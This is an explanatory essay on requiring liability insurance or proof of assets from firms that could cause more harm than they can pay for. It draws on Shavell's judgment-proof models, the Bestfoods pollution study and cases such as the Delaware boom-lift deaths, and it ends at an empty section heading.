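# Requiring liability insurance from those who could cause more harm than they can pay for

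## Liability, insolvency and insurance: what the reader needs to know first

Courts order people and companies to pay for harm they wrongfully cause, but some do not have the money. Many laws therefore require whoever runs a dangerous activity to prove, before it begins, that they could pay for harm up to a stated sum, through assets, a bond, a guarantee or insurance. Lawyers call this a financial responsibility requirement. The most familiar version is compulsory liability insurance, a legal duty to hold a policy that pays damages the insured owes to others. Most drivers know it from motor insurance.

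Jovan and Bryan Maldonado-Andino, brothers aged 23 and 22, died on 2 November 2020 in Bethany Beach, Delaware. They were working on a phone antenna about 120 feet up a water tower when their boom lift tipped over in a high wind. The lift's manual gave a maximum wind speed of 28 miles an hour, and gusts at the site were between 35 and 44, according to Judge Jones's pre-trial opinion in *Andino v. Nexius Solutions, Inc.* (2026). The brothers worked for a subcontractor, Velex, which belonged to a family of companies headed by the general contractor, Nexius Solutions. Another company in the family, Myndco, trained the workers. Neither brother had completed the training for the lift.

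Their parents sued Nexius and Myndco. In April 2026 a jury found both companies negligent and put the damages at $18.2 million. Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky's *Phila. Lawyers Overcome ‘Contributory Recklessness’ to Win $18.2M*, an account from the family's law firm, gives the division of fault as 65 per cent to Nexius, 30 to Myndco and 5 to the brothers themselves. But both companies had filed for bankruptcy in June 2023, as the trade press reported in Wireless Estimator's *Families win $18.2 Million verdict in tower deaths* (2026). With their sister companies they owed about $600 million to more than a thousand creditors, and the trustee in charge of finding assets to share out found none. In March 2024 a bankruptcy judge let the family go on with the suit, on the terms that they could collect only from whatever insurance the companies had. (The individual awards that Wireless Estimator lists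 add up to $17.3 million, which is the verdict less the brothers' 5 per cent.)

It is unclear how much insurance Nexius had. A 2022 version of its contract with T-Mobile, its customer, required at least $6 million, but that version is later than the accident, and Nexius may not have bought exactly the required amount. If it bought only the minimum, its policies would cover about a third of the verdict.

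By the time the jury sat, no ruling could put money into either company. Only a bigger policy, a sum set aside or a richer party's promise to pay, arranged before the lift went up, could have helped the family. T-Mobile had asked for some of this by contract, but a customer asks mainly for its own protection. In some other dangerous trades, nobody asks. In April 2013 a fertilizer plant in the town of West, Texas, exploded, killing 15 people, injuring more than 260 and damaging more than 150 buildings off the site, according to federal investigators quoted in the Center for Homeland Defense and Security's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion*. The plant had $1 million of liability insurance and no further cover, a lawyer for the owner told the Los Angeles Times in *Texas plant that exploded had $1 million in liability insurance* (2013). Four Texas agencies had some oversight of such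 plants, but none required liability insurance, the state's insurance department told the trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (2013).

To decide when the law should require people to prove in advance that they could pay for harm they cause, we need to know what liability is meant to achieve and why it so often fails to make those responsible pay.

### What liability is for

The two main aims of liability are to compensate victims and to deter harm, since someone who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. In *The Judgment-Proof Society*, Gilles (2006) divides the first aim into corrective justice, the idea that the wrongdoer should repair the wrong, and loss-spreading, the idea that many people should each bear a little of a loss that would ruin one person. Liability insurance is the main way to spread losses.

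A fund can compensate victims without changing wrongdoers' incentives. Missouri runs such a fund for victims who hold a final judgment they cannot collect, who settled for a policy limit that was too low, or whose claim failed because the wrongdoer went bankrupt (Missouri Department of Labor, *Who is eligible to make a claim?*).

Courts apply one of two basic rules. Under negligence, a firm is liable only for harm caused by insufficient care, while under strict liability it is liable for the harm it causes whatever care it took. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that a firm that takes proper care therefore escapes liability entirely under negligence, but under strict liability only becomes less likely to have to pay.

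Care is how cautiously someone does something, and activity level is how much of it they do. For a firm that uses boom lifts, care includes training the crew and stopping work in high wind, and activity level is the number of days it uses them. Some lifts will tip over even when everybody is careful. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for those accidents, so the rule gives it no reason to use lifts on fewer days. Strict liability does, because each extra day adds to what the firm can expect to pay.

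All of this assumes that the defendant can pay. A defendant is judgment-proof if they cannot pay in full the damages for which a court could hold them liable. This is a matter of degree, and it depends as much on the size of the harm as on the defendant's wealth. In Gilles's example, a person with $20,000 is not judgment-proof against a claim for $10,000, but is 80 per cent judgment-proof against one for $100,000 and 98 per cent against one for $1 million. A company worth hundreds of millions can also be judgment-proof if its accidents could cost billions.

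Being judgment-proof undermines both aims, because the victim is not fully paid and the injurer, who can lose no more than they have, has less reason to be careful. It also keeps some claims from being brought. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of what they recover, so, as Gilles observes of claims against individuals, they tend to turn down good cases where the defendant has neither assets nor insurance. A count of unpaid judgments would miss claims dropped for this reason. The Maldonado-Andino case is unusual because someone pursued it to a verdict.

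### Why liability stops at a firm's assets

A company is a legal person separate from its shareholders. If it cannot pay its debts, they lose what they invested and owe nothing more. Barber, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, gives the usual justification for limited liability, that people are more willing to invest in a business if they do not have to risk all their personal wealth.

A victim can ask a court to set aside the legal separation between a company and the people behind it, and make those people pay. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil, and it means a second case after the first. In June 1954 a girl drowned in a public swimming pool in California. The company that ran the pool was three months old and leased the pool. Her parents won $10,000 against the company, then sued an individual, Cavaney, to establish personal liability for the judgment. Seven years after the drowning,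 Traynor (1961) wrote in *Minton v. Cavaney* that the judgment "remains unsatisfied".

Limited liability also applies within a group of companies. A parent company is a shareholder of its subsidiaries, so a group can place its dangerous work in a company that owns little. The Nexius group had separate companies for field work and for training, and a contract between Nexius and Velex made Velex solely responsible for safe working conditions. The family suing Nexius overcame that contract only by showing that Nexius had in practice overseen safety at Velex's sites. The jury accepted this, but by then Nexius had no assets either.

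A company's lenders may have first claim on its assets. A secured creditor has a claim on particular property if the borrower does not repay, as a mortgage lender has on a house. When the borrower fails, secured creditors are paid first from the value of that property. Suppose a company has assets of $10 million, owes a bank $8 million secured on all of them, and owes its suppliers $10 million with no security. A victim then wins a judgment for $10 million, which the assets would cover if the company had no other debts. The bank takes its $8 million. The victim and the suppliers share the remaining $2 million in proportion to their claims, so the victim gets $1 million, or less after the lawyers and any creditors with statutory priority are paid.

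Something like this happened at Nexius. Its secured lenders held a foreclosure sale on 20 January 2023, according to a letter quoted in Wireless Estimator's *Nexius crashes and burns its dedicated construction supply chain* (2023). A competitor bought assets at the sale but declined to take on the debts. The bankruptcy filing came more than four months later.

In the United States, a bankruptcy filing halts lawsuits against the debtor, which is why the family needed a judge's permission to continue. Under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code, a trustee sells what is left and closes the business. Under Chapter 11, the company usually keeps trading while it negotiates with creditors over its debts, which can include a large judgment. An Illinois taxi company filed under Chapter 11 within hours of a jury awarding nearly $26 million to a man left brain-damaged by a crash and to his wife. Their lawyer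 said they "may never see a dime", according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer and wife win $26M jury verdict*.

Banks protect themselves against a borrower's insolvency when they negotiate a loan. They take security and routinely require personal guarantees from the owners of small companies. LoPucki observes in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that these owners then have limited liability towards the people they injure but unlimited liability towards their bank. A passer-by cannot negotiate terms before an accident, so a financial responsibility requirement can be seen as the state bargaining on the passer-by's behalf.

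LoPucki also predicted that cheap computerised record-keeping would let even large companies move their wealth out of creditors' reach, and that this would eventually end liability. Other scholars of company law disputed this forecast, but his narrower point does not depend on it. A company can be rich and still judgment-proof if it holds its wealth in forms that a court cannot seize.

### How a liability policy works

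The buyer of a liability policy pays a premium, and in return the insurer pays damages that the buyer comes to owe to other people. One policy for company directors, quoted in Simpson Thacher's *Insurance Law Alert* (2026), covers sums that an insured "is legally obligated to pay", and liability policies commonly use similar wording. If the insured isn't liable for a harm, the insurer owes nothing, however bad the harm, and making the insurance compulsory doesn't change that.

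The policy limit is the most an insurer will pay under a policy. A policy usually has one limit for each accident and another for all accidents in the policy period. T-Mobile's contract required limits of $1 million per accident and $2 million in total, plus a second policy (an "umbrella") for $5 million more once the first ran out. The deductible is the first part of each loss, which the insured pays. With a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $1 million, a judgment for $500,000 costs the insured $50,000. A judgment for $3 million leaves the insured owing at least $2 million, which a judgment-proof insured will not pay. The deductible can also hurt the victim of a bankrupt firm if the policy lets the insurer wait to pay until the firm has paid the deductible.

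An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy. Insurers almost always exclude deliberate wrongs. Other exclusions can remove the risk a firm is best known for. When the drug company Endo was sued over opioids, a court held that an exclusion for injuries from the company's own products barred cover for those claims, as Zalma reports on an insurance blog. If a law sets the policy limit but doesn't address exclusions, a firm may comply by buying a policy that covers a customer's fall in the lobby but not the harm that concerned legislators.

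Many liability policies also oblige the insurer to defend the insured by hiring and paying lawyers. Two law firms defended Nexius and Myndco for years after both companies had run out of money, and Wireless Estimator infers that insurers almost certainly paid. Under some policies the cost of the defence comes out of the limit, so a long trial leaves less money for the victim. The duty to defend does not cover every claim. In February 2026 a federal judge in Florida ruled that an insurer need not defend a law firm in a dispute over a trial consultant's fees, because the policy did not cover such claims, as Bolado reported in *Insurer Dodges Spinoff Coverage Suit From 'Maya' Verdict* (2026).

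Insurance creates moral hazard, the loss of caution that follows when someone else bears the cost of an accident. Deductibles reduce it by leaving the insured with part of the loss. A premium that falls when the insured takes precautions also reduces it, but only if the insurer can observe them. Shavell contrasts safety devices, whose installation an insurer can check cheaply, with the quality of operators' training at a nuclear plant, which may be too hard to judge. The Delaware accident mostly involved precautions that are hard to observe. An insurer could have read the company's rule against using lifts in winds above 20 miles an hour, but it would have had much more trouble finding out whether workers followed it.

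For the victim, a policy has a large advantage over the insured's own wealth because the insurer's money does not go to the bank or the suppliers. The court told Nexius's other creditors not to bother filing claims, and only the insurance made the family's lawsuit worth bringing.

### The forms that proof of means can take

A firm can usually prove its means in one of four ways, and laws differ in which of them they accept.

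| Form | What the firm shows | Who pays the victim | Who bears the cost in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | Enough wealth of its own, or money in an account reserved for claims | The firm | The firm |
| Bond | A promise by a surety, often an insurance company, to pay up to a fixed sum if the firm does not | The surety, if the firm fails to | The firm, if the surety can recover the money from it |
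| Guarantee | A promise to pay by a parent company or a bank | The guarantor, if the firm fails to | The firm, or the guarantor if the firm is insolvent |
| Insurance | A liability policy with a stated limit | The insurer | The insurer, out of many firms' premiums; the firm bears the deductible and anything above the limit |

A minimum asset requirement is a financial responsibility requirement that can be met only by holding assets of a stated value. A firm can meet it and still lose those assets before it has to pay for an accident. Wireless Estimator describes Nexius as a $1 billion enterprise in 2022, and a year later it was bankrupt. It might well have passed an asset test on the day of the accident, five and a half years before the verdict. Money in a reserved account avoids this problem but ties up capital that the firm could use elsewhere. Bonds and guarantees bring in someone else's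 wealth, but the surety or bank will want to know whether the firm can repay it, so the firms least able to pay for accidents may be unable to get a bond. LoPucki cites Richard Posner's 1976 proposal that every corporation in a dangerous business should post a bond equal to the highest reasonable estimate of its probable liability for accidents.

Some lawyers and legislators fear that a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, could cause more harm than its developer could pay for. Requiring frontier AI developers to prove in advance that they could pay would extend to software a technique that governments first developed for physical dangers such as cars and nuclear reactors.

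## How limited assets weaken the reason to take care

A firm that must pay for its accidents will buy a safety measure if it costs less than the damages the firm can expect to avoid. A judgment-proof firm does not count any damages it could not pay. Shavell modeled this in 1986, and later work builds on that model.

### Too little care

In the model, an injurer chooses a level of care, *x*, measured by its cost. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, but each additional dollar of care reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes a fixed amount of harm, *l*, which is greater than the injurer's assets, *y*.

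Society bears both the cost of care, *x*, and the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, multiplied by its size, *l*. Shavell calls the level of care that minimizes the total, *x + p(x)l*, the efficient level, *x\**. At that level, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar, and any further dollar would reduce it by less.

Under strict liability the injurer owes the full harm, *l*, after every accident but can pay only its assets, *y*. If it cares only about its average costs (economists call this being risk-neutral), it minimises *x + p(x)y*, its spending on care plus its expected payments. It stops spending when the last dollar of care saves it a dollar in expected payments, even though that dollar prevents *l/y* dollars of expected harm. An injurer whose assets are a fifth of the harm therefore turns down precautions that would prevent almost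 $5 of harm for each dollar spent. Care rises with assets, and an injurer with few enough assets takes no care.

Suppose an uninsured firm has $2 billion in assets, and its activity has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. A safety measure costing $50 million a year would reduce that chance to 0.4 per cent. Expected harm would fall from $100 million a year to $40 million, so society would save $60 million for $50 million. But the firm can pay no more than its $2 billion in assets, so its own expected payment would fall only from $20 million a year to $8 million. The firm declines the measure because it would spend $50 million to save $12 million.

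Harm in the model has a fixed size, but in practice many precautions limit the damage after something has gone wrong, like a wall around a storage tank. The shortage of assets matters even more for these precautions. A measure that halved the harm to $5 billion and left the risk at 1 per cent would save society $50 million a year but save the firm nothing, because the firm would lose its $2 billion either way.

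Shavell assumes that care uses up effort rather than money. If it uses up money, the firm has a stronger reason to take care, because the spending leaves less for victims to collect after an accident and so shifts some of the cost to them. In the example, this raises the firm's saving only from $12 million to $12.2 million, and Shavell judges the effect unimportant. But the effect grows with the probability of an accident, and a firm with a high chance of an accident and assets not far below the harm might even spend too much on care. The theoretical prediction that richer firms are safer also becomes unclear once the size of the damages is uncertain, as Alberini and Austin (1999) note in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of chemical spills.

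### Why negligence does better, up to a point

Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the required care is not liable, and Shavell assumes that courts require the efficient level of care. In the example, a court would require the firm to buy the measure, because it costs $50 million and prevents $60 million of harm.

The measure costs $50 million a year, and a firm that buys it owes no damages. Without it, a firm expects to pay 1 per cent of its assets in damages. For our firm that is $20 million, so it still declines the measure, but a firm with more than $5 billion in assets would buy it. Under strict liability, a firm would buy it only if its assets exceeded about $8.3 billion, because it would still pay for accidents the measure failed to prevent.

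| Firm's assets | Yearly saving from the measure under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Does the firm spend the $50 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 billion | $12 million | $20 million | Under neither rule |
| $6 billion | $36 million | $60 million | Only under negligence |
| $10 billion | $60 million | $100 million | Under both rules |

Shavell proves that this pattern is general. Under negligence, an injurer takes the efficient level of care if its assets exceed a threshold, which is lower than the harm. Below the threshold, the injurer ignores the court's standard and takes the same inadequate care as under strict liability.

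The result depends on victims being able to prove negligence. If they could prove it only half the time, a firm without the measure would expect to pay half of 1 per cent of its assets. It would then need $10 billion in assets for the measure to be worth buying, more than it would need under strict liability. So a negligence rule may lose its advantage where courts can't easily tell what a careful firm would have done.

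### Too much of the activity

The firm must also decide whether to run the activity at all. Suppose the activity earns it $60 million a year before safety spending and damages. The firm skips the measure, expects to pay $20 million in damages, and goes ahead. Expected harm is $100 million, so the activity costs society $40 million a year more than it brings in.

Running it more safely would not make it worthwhile, because the measure and the remaining expected harm would together cost $90 million. So a regulator who ordered the firm to buy the measure would solve only part of the problem. The firm would spend $50 million on it, expect to pay $8 million in damages, and still come out $2 million ahead. Shavell notes that safety regulation generally does not charge a firm for the harm that remains after it complies.

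A firm with $10 billion would stay out under strict liability, since it would bear the whole $90 million. Under negligence, it would go ahead, pay for the measure, and keep the remaining $10 million of its gain. Victims would be left with $40 million a year of expected harm, for which the firm would owe nothing. Shavell adds that a lack of assets makes this weakness of negligence worse.

For a firm of middling wealth, the choice between strict liability and negligence depends on whether the main concern is how carefully the firm operates or whether it should operate at all. A firm as poor as the one in the example gets both decisions wrong under either rule.

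### Pressures that the model leaves out

The model assumes that the injurer fears only losing its assets, but real firms and the people who run them have other things to lose.

One is reputation. Under strict liability, the measure is worth buying only if the owners stand to lose about $8.3 billion from an accident, which is $6.3 billion more than the firm's assets. Damage to their reputation could make up some of the difference, but probably less than it first appears. If the $2 billion is what the firm would sell for, it already includes the future profits that customers' trust will bring, so losing those profits doesn't add to the owners' loss. That leaves damage to the owners' other businesses or to their chances of raising money again, which they can limit by putting the dangerous work in a subsidiary with a different name.

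Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money. Shavell suggests that someone who would be careless if only their assets were at stake might take more care for fear of prison, though he notes that such penalties are expensive for society to impose. A company can't go to prison, so a prosecutor has to find a person who was at fault. That can be hard if the accident resulted from a safety budget that many people had approved.

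Managers usually set a firm's safety budget, and their interests differ from the shareholders'. A manager whose salary and career depend on one firm may fear its bankruptcy more than an investor with shares in hundreds of firms does, and so may spend more on safety than the model predicts. Share options have the opposite effect, because their holder gains when the share price rises well above the exercise price but loses no more if it falls to zero than if it falls just below the exercise price.

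The model also leaves out victims who do business with the injurer. Suppose that all the harm in the example would fall on the firm's customers, who know the risk and the firm's finances. Without the measure, they expect $80 million a year in uncompensated harm (1 per cent of $8 billion), and they will pay that much less for the product. With the measure, they expect only $32 million, so the firm can charge $48 million more. The firm also saves $12 million in damages. Its total benefit is $60 million, the same as the saving to society, and it buys the measure.

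Customers can pay more to a firm that protects them, but only if they can see whether it has done so, and few can inspect a supplier's precautions or read its accounts. Employees who know that a job is dangerous can similarly ask for higher pay. People who live near a plant have no price or wage to adjust, so the model in which limited assets weaken a firm's reason to take care fits them best.

### What polluters did when liability changed

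Researchers have tested whether these other pressures make up for a lack of assets by looking at what firms do when their exposure to liability changes. The most detailed evidence concerns toxic waste. A 1980 American law, usually known as Superfund, makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites, even after the sites have closed. The bill can exceed what a large company owns. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) lists federal claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered a fraction of what it had claimed.

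If a subsidiary couldn't pay for a clean-up, the government could try to collect from its parent company. Until 1998, the government's chances of success depended on where the plant was. In seven of the eleven federal appeals circuits in the study, courts held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or, in some circuits, if they had the power to control it. In the other four, the government had to pierce the corporate veil. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable only if the veil could be pierced or if the parent had itself run the polluting plant. The ruling gave parents with plants in the seven circuits protection that parents elsewhere already had.

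Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of circuits before and after the ruling, using the plants' reports to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1994 and 2003. The sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent and plants that use the same chemicals, so a change in one company's fortunes or in the demand for one chemical should not distort the results. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others.

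Several details suggest that the ruling caused the increase. Releases did not rise at plants without a parent company, even though these plants were in the same circuits and would have been affected by any local change in the economy or in attitudes to pollution. Releases into air and water, which Superfund enforcement focuses on less than releases into the ground, did not clearly change either. The increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, as the model predicts, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. However, Akey and Appel warn that the plants they compare within such subgroups also differ in other ways. Investors also seem to have thought the case valuable to parent companies. Shares in the more exposed parents gained about 1 per cent relative to the rest after the Supreme Court heard arguments, though they made no further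 gain when it ruled.

Plants became less likely to improve their production processes in ways that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Akey and Appel put this fall at 15 to 17 per cent in their introduction and at 16 to 35 per cent in their detailed results, which show a larger effect for plants with publicly traded parents. Output and employment did not measurably change. Akey and Appel suggest this is because the costs of preventing and cleaning up ground pollution are often fixed, so avoiding them does not make an extra unit of output cheaper. The study therefore supports Shavell's prediction about care but offers little support for his prediction about activity.

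Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution was concentrated in companies whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price. They found no clear effect in other companies. This suggests that the way a company pays its managers can make the problem worse.

The direction of the effect is more certain than the figure of 5 to 9 per cent. In nearly 85 per cent of the records, the plant released none of the chemical into the ground. Zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. This is common practice, but Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and count-like) data in finance*, show that it produces estimates that have no natural interpretation and can have the wrong sign. Three of Akey and Appel's other results do not rely on these logarithms. Process improvements fell, the share of plants' total releases that went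 into the ground rose, and, among plants with publicly traded parents, the chance of releasing any of a given chemical into the ground rose by about 3 percentage points. Because these results agree on the direction, it seems likely that pollution did increase, though the amount is harder to determine.

Reputation, criminal law and a separate federal law on waste at working sites applied in both groups of circuits throughout and did not prevent the change. However, ground pollution builds up over years of ordinary operation, and a firm might respond differently to a 1 per cent chance of a disaster, which its managers may never have thought about in these terms.

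### Moving the danger to smaller firms

In the model, the injurer's assets are fixed, but a firm can also arrange to have fewer assets exposed to liability by moving dangerous work to a smaller company. In 1973 Allied Chemical, a large manufacturer, handed its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the finished Kepone back to it. Pesticide dust covered the floor of the plant, and its fumes sometimes stopped the traffic outside. The Environmental Protection Agency imposed a fine of $3.8 million. According to Alberini and Austin, Life Sciences was by then worth $32, and nobody ever paid the fine.

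Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that this was a general pattern. They focused on workplace hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. The delay gives a firm time to move the dangerous stage of production to a separate company, which may have few assets or may have closed by the time workers fall ill. They tested the idea with a regression on small firms' entry into the American economy between 1967 and 1980. Liability rules changed in the early 1970s, and Ringleb and Wiggins (2002), in a reprint of the study, link the new rules to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors.

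The entry of small firms does not prove that anyone was avoiding liability. A change in liability alters costs and prices throughout an industry, which can draw in new firms even if all of them could pay for the harm they cause. Data on who did the dangerous work and how much harm resulted would help distinguish the two explanations.

Alberini and Austin studied how strict liability for polluters affected the severity of hazardous substance spills between 1987 and 1995, when the number of states imposing it under their own clean-up laws rose from 27 to 40. A simple comparison is misleading, because states with worse spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. After allowing for this, they found that strict liability made spills less severe. They also found signs that larger firms were passing riskier processes to small firms partly sheltered from liability, and judged the practice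 widespread.

A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* again finds that strict liability reduces spills and that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but it is more cautious about the number of small firms, which it reports has not necessarily grown. This weakens the claim that liability brings many new small companies into dangerous trades. Existing small companies may still take on more of the dangerous work, which would be just as bad for anyone they injure. The two studies also cover different decades and dangers. A firm has far more time to rearrange its business when a disease appears twenty years after exposure than when somebody reports a spill the same day.

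## Choosing between minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A government can bar firms with few assets from dangerous work by setting a minimum asset requirement, or it can let them operate if they buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005) extended his 1986 model to compare the two policies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Which is better depends largely on whether insurers can tell careful firms from careless ones.

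In the extended model, injurers differ in their assets and in what they gain from the activity, and they are strictly liable for harm. The government can check their assets but can't see how careful they are. Insurers charge actuarially fair premiums, which equal the payouts they expect to make.

### What an asset minimum does

In Shavell's model, an asset minimum helps only by keeping out the poorest firms, which would take the least care and be the most willing to go ahead with an activity that does more harm than good. Firms that meet the minimum don't become more careful, because they have no more to lose than before.

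Shavell shows that some minimum asset requirement is worth having if, and only if, the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care. Firms with no assets take no care and go ahead however little they gain. In the earlier example, where an activity has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, each such firm causes $100 million a year in expected harm. If these firms gain less than $100 million a year on average, society is better off without them.

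But some poor firms do more good than harm. Suppose the firm with $2 billion in assets gains $150 million a year from the activity, rather than the $60 million assumed earlier. Even if it takes no precautions, its gain exceeds the expected harm by $50 million. A $10 billion asset minimum would exclude the firm in either case.

Because a minimum also keeps out useful firms, the best minimum in the model is always lower than the harm an accident would cause. If that harm is $10 billion, lowering the minimum from $10 billion to $9.9 billion lets in firms that can pay for almost all of it. These firms behave almost as well as they should, so society loses very little from their remaining errors and gains the full benefit of the useful firms among them.

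Shavell notes that firms may also respond by raising capital. If they can raise it cheaply, the minimum asset requirement should be higher, since fewer useful firms will drop out. Extra capital also leads firms to take more care. A firm that raised its assets from $2 billion to more than $8.3 billion would buy the $50 million safety measure without being required to.

### When the insurer can observe care

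Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover instead. The fair premium is $100 million a year for a firm without the safety measure and $40 million for a firm with it. An insurer that can check whether the measure is in place will offer the lower premium to a firm that has it, so the firm spends $50 million on the measure to save $60 million in premiums. Without insurance, the measure would have saved the firm only $12 million, so the firm would have rejected it.

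The premium also corrects the firm's decision about whether to run the activity. The measure and the premium together cost $90 million, so a firm that would gain $60 million from the activity gives it up, and one that would gain $150 million continues. The firm pays for the remaining risk every year, whether or not there is an accident, so it no longer benefits from being too poor to pay afterwards.

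The requirement Shavell studies, which he found in most of the statutes he examined, lets a firm count its own assets towards the required total. A firm with assets *y* facing a required total *z* pays a premium *π* for just enough cover *c* that its remaining assets plus the cover reach the total: *y − π + c = z*. It pays the premium whether or not there is an accident, and loses its remaining assets, *y − π*, if there is one. If it spends *x* on care and the probability of an accident is *p(x)*, its expected cost is *x + π + p(x)(y − π)*. A fair premium is *p(x)c*, so this simplifies to *x + p(x)z*. If the required total equals the harm, this is also the cost to society, so the firm chooses the efficient level of care.

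Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset minimum when insurers observe how much care firms take. A requirement of $10 billion in cover shuts out only firms that can't pay the $40 million premium. An asset minimum of $40 million would shut out the same firms, but a firm with $41 million would then operate with only $41 million to lose.

Some people may still be unable to afford the premium. A driver may value driving at far more than the harm it is likely to cause but lack the money for full cover, because the enjoyment of driving brings in no income. The best requirement for individuals may therefore be less than the full harm they could cause. Firms do earn income from their activities, and Shavell concludes that requiring full cover will not shut out useful firms if they can borrow against those earnings. Borrowing is easier for an established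 business than for a new one whose profits are years away, and real premiums also include the insurer's costs and profit on top of expected claims.

### When the insurer cannot observe care

If the insurer can't tell whether the firm has bought the measure, it can't offer a discount for it. The firm would pay the same premium either way and, with $10 billion of cover, would lose nothing in an accident, so it doesn't spend the $50 million. The insurer expects this and charges $100 million.

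Insurance also removes the caution that the firm had before. Suppose a cheaper measure, costing $10 million a year, would reduce the risk by the same amount. The firm would buy it if uninsured, because it would save $12 million a year in expected payments, but would drop it once fully insured. Expected harm would then rise from $40 million a year to $100 million. The insurance requirement would have made accidents more likely, though victims would receive the whole $10 billion instead of $2 billion.

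The table shows what the firm with $2 billion chooses under each arrangement. In the last two columns, only the $50 million measure is available.

| Arrangement | Buys the $50 million measure? | Buys the $10 million measure? | Runs an activity worth $60 million a year? | Runs an activity worth $150 million a year? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No requirement | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $10 billion of cover, care observed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
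| $10 billion of cover, care not observed | No | No | No | Yes |
| $10 billion asset minimum | Cannot operate | Cannot operate | No | No |

Even when insurers know nothing about how much care a firm takes, compulsory insurance leads the firm to decide correctly whether to run an activity, as long as the insurer knows how much of it the firm does. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, thinks the amount of activity is usually easier to observe than care, since an insurer can count miles driven or gallons of oil shipped.

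### What a deductible restores

An insurer can leave part of the loss with the firm. Shavell gives the example of a $1,000 precaution that reduces the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10 per cent to 7 per cent. Someone with full cover won't pay for it. But someone with $60,000 of cover bears the other $40,000, so they take the precaution because it saves them $1,200 on average. Their premium also falls, because the insurer knows that people with this policy will be careful.

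A deductible works less well for a judgment-proof firm, because it can't be larger than the firm's assets. The $10 million measure reduces the chance of an accident by 0.6 percentage points, so the firm will buy it only if it bears at least $1.67 billion of the loss, which our firm can afford. To make it buy the $50 million measure, the deductible would have to be more than $8.3 billion, over four times what the firm owns. So a deductible can make the firm about as careful as it would be without insurance, which was already not careful enough.

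Letting a firm count its own assets towards the requirement can't quite restore the incentive to take care that it would have without insurance, because the premium uses up some of those assets. If our firm counts its assets towards a $10 billion requirement, it needs about $8.1 billion of cover, which costs about $81 million when the insurer expects no precautions. That leaves the firm with $1.92 billion to lose, so the most it would pay for the reduction in risk falls from $12 million to $11.5 million. Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard. The effect is minor here because accidents are rare, so premiums are small compared with assets. Letting firms count their own assets therefore reduces care much less than making them buy full cover, provided the assets are still there when the accident happens.

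An insurer that can't inspect the firm beforehand may be able to investigate after an accident and refuse to pay if the firm skipped an agreed precaution. Shavell notes that such a policy would give the right incentives to injurers who can pay in full, but our firm can't. Skipping the precaution would give it a 1 per cent chance of losing its $2 billion, an expected loss of $20 million a year, so it still wouldn't spend $50 million on the precaution. Its victims would also lose the insurer's money if the firm had been careless.

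Where insurers can't observe care, forbidding liability insurance might even be better than requiring it. People who dislike risk may buy some cover voluntarily, although their assets are less than the harm they could cause, and then take less care. A ban would leave everything they own at risk, giving them more reason to be careful. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance completely, and many American courts will not enforce cover for certain deliberate wrongs. For accidents on the scale of the example, though, a ban would leave most of the harm uncompensated and do nothing to stop activities that are not worth their risks.

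### Weighing the two when care is hidden

Shavell finds that neither minimum assets nor compulsory insurance is always better if insurers can't observe care. He proves this with two examples. In the first, each person's activity has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 100, whatever care they take. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and one-third would gain 15. The expected harm is 10, so only those who would gain 15 should take part. An asset minimum of 50 keeps out everyone who would gain 5, since anyone who meets it expects to pay at least 5 in damages. But it also keeps out people who would gain 15 and own less than 50. Compulsory cover of 100 costs 10, which deters everyone who would gain 5 but admits anyone who would gain 15 and can pay the premium.

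In the second example, care costs 2.49 and reduces the chance of harm from 15 per cent to 10 per cent. Half the people own 50 and half own 20. Those who own 50 take care because it reduces their expected loss by 2.50, but those who own 20 do not. An asset minimum of 50 admits only the people who take care. An insurance requirement high enough to deter the poorer people also makes the richer people buy cover, and the premium leaves them with less than 46.34 to lose. Care would then reduce their expected loss by less than 2.32, so they stop taking it.

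This second result depends on the precaution being barely worthwhile. If care cost 2, the richer people would still take care after paying the premium, and an insurance requirement of 87 would do as well as the asset minimum. The example shows that an asset minimum can be better, but gives no reason to think it often is. The case for an asset minimum is stronger when the law makes firms buy full cover, because they then have none of their own assets at stake, and when most firms worth having are already rich.

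Shavell judges both instruments mainly by their effect on behavior. Legislators often want to compensate victims too, but he considers lawsuits a very expensive way to do it. He cites a 2002 industry estimate that American victims received only 42 per cent of what defendants paid, with lawyers taking much of the rest. That is a good argument against requiring insurance solely to compensate victims of ordinary accidents. The argument is weaker when a firm might cause billions of dollars in harm to strangers who have no other insurance.

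### When the victims are customers

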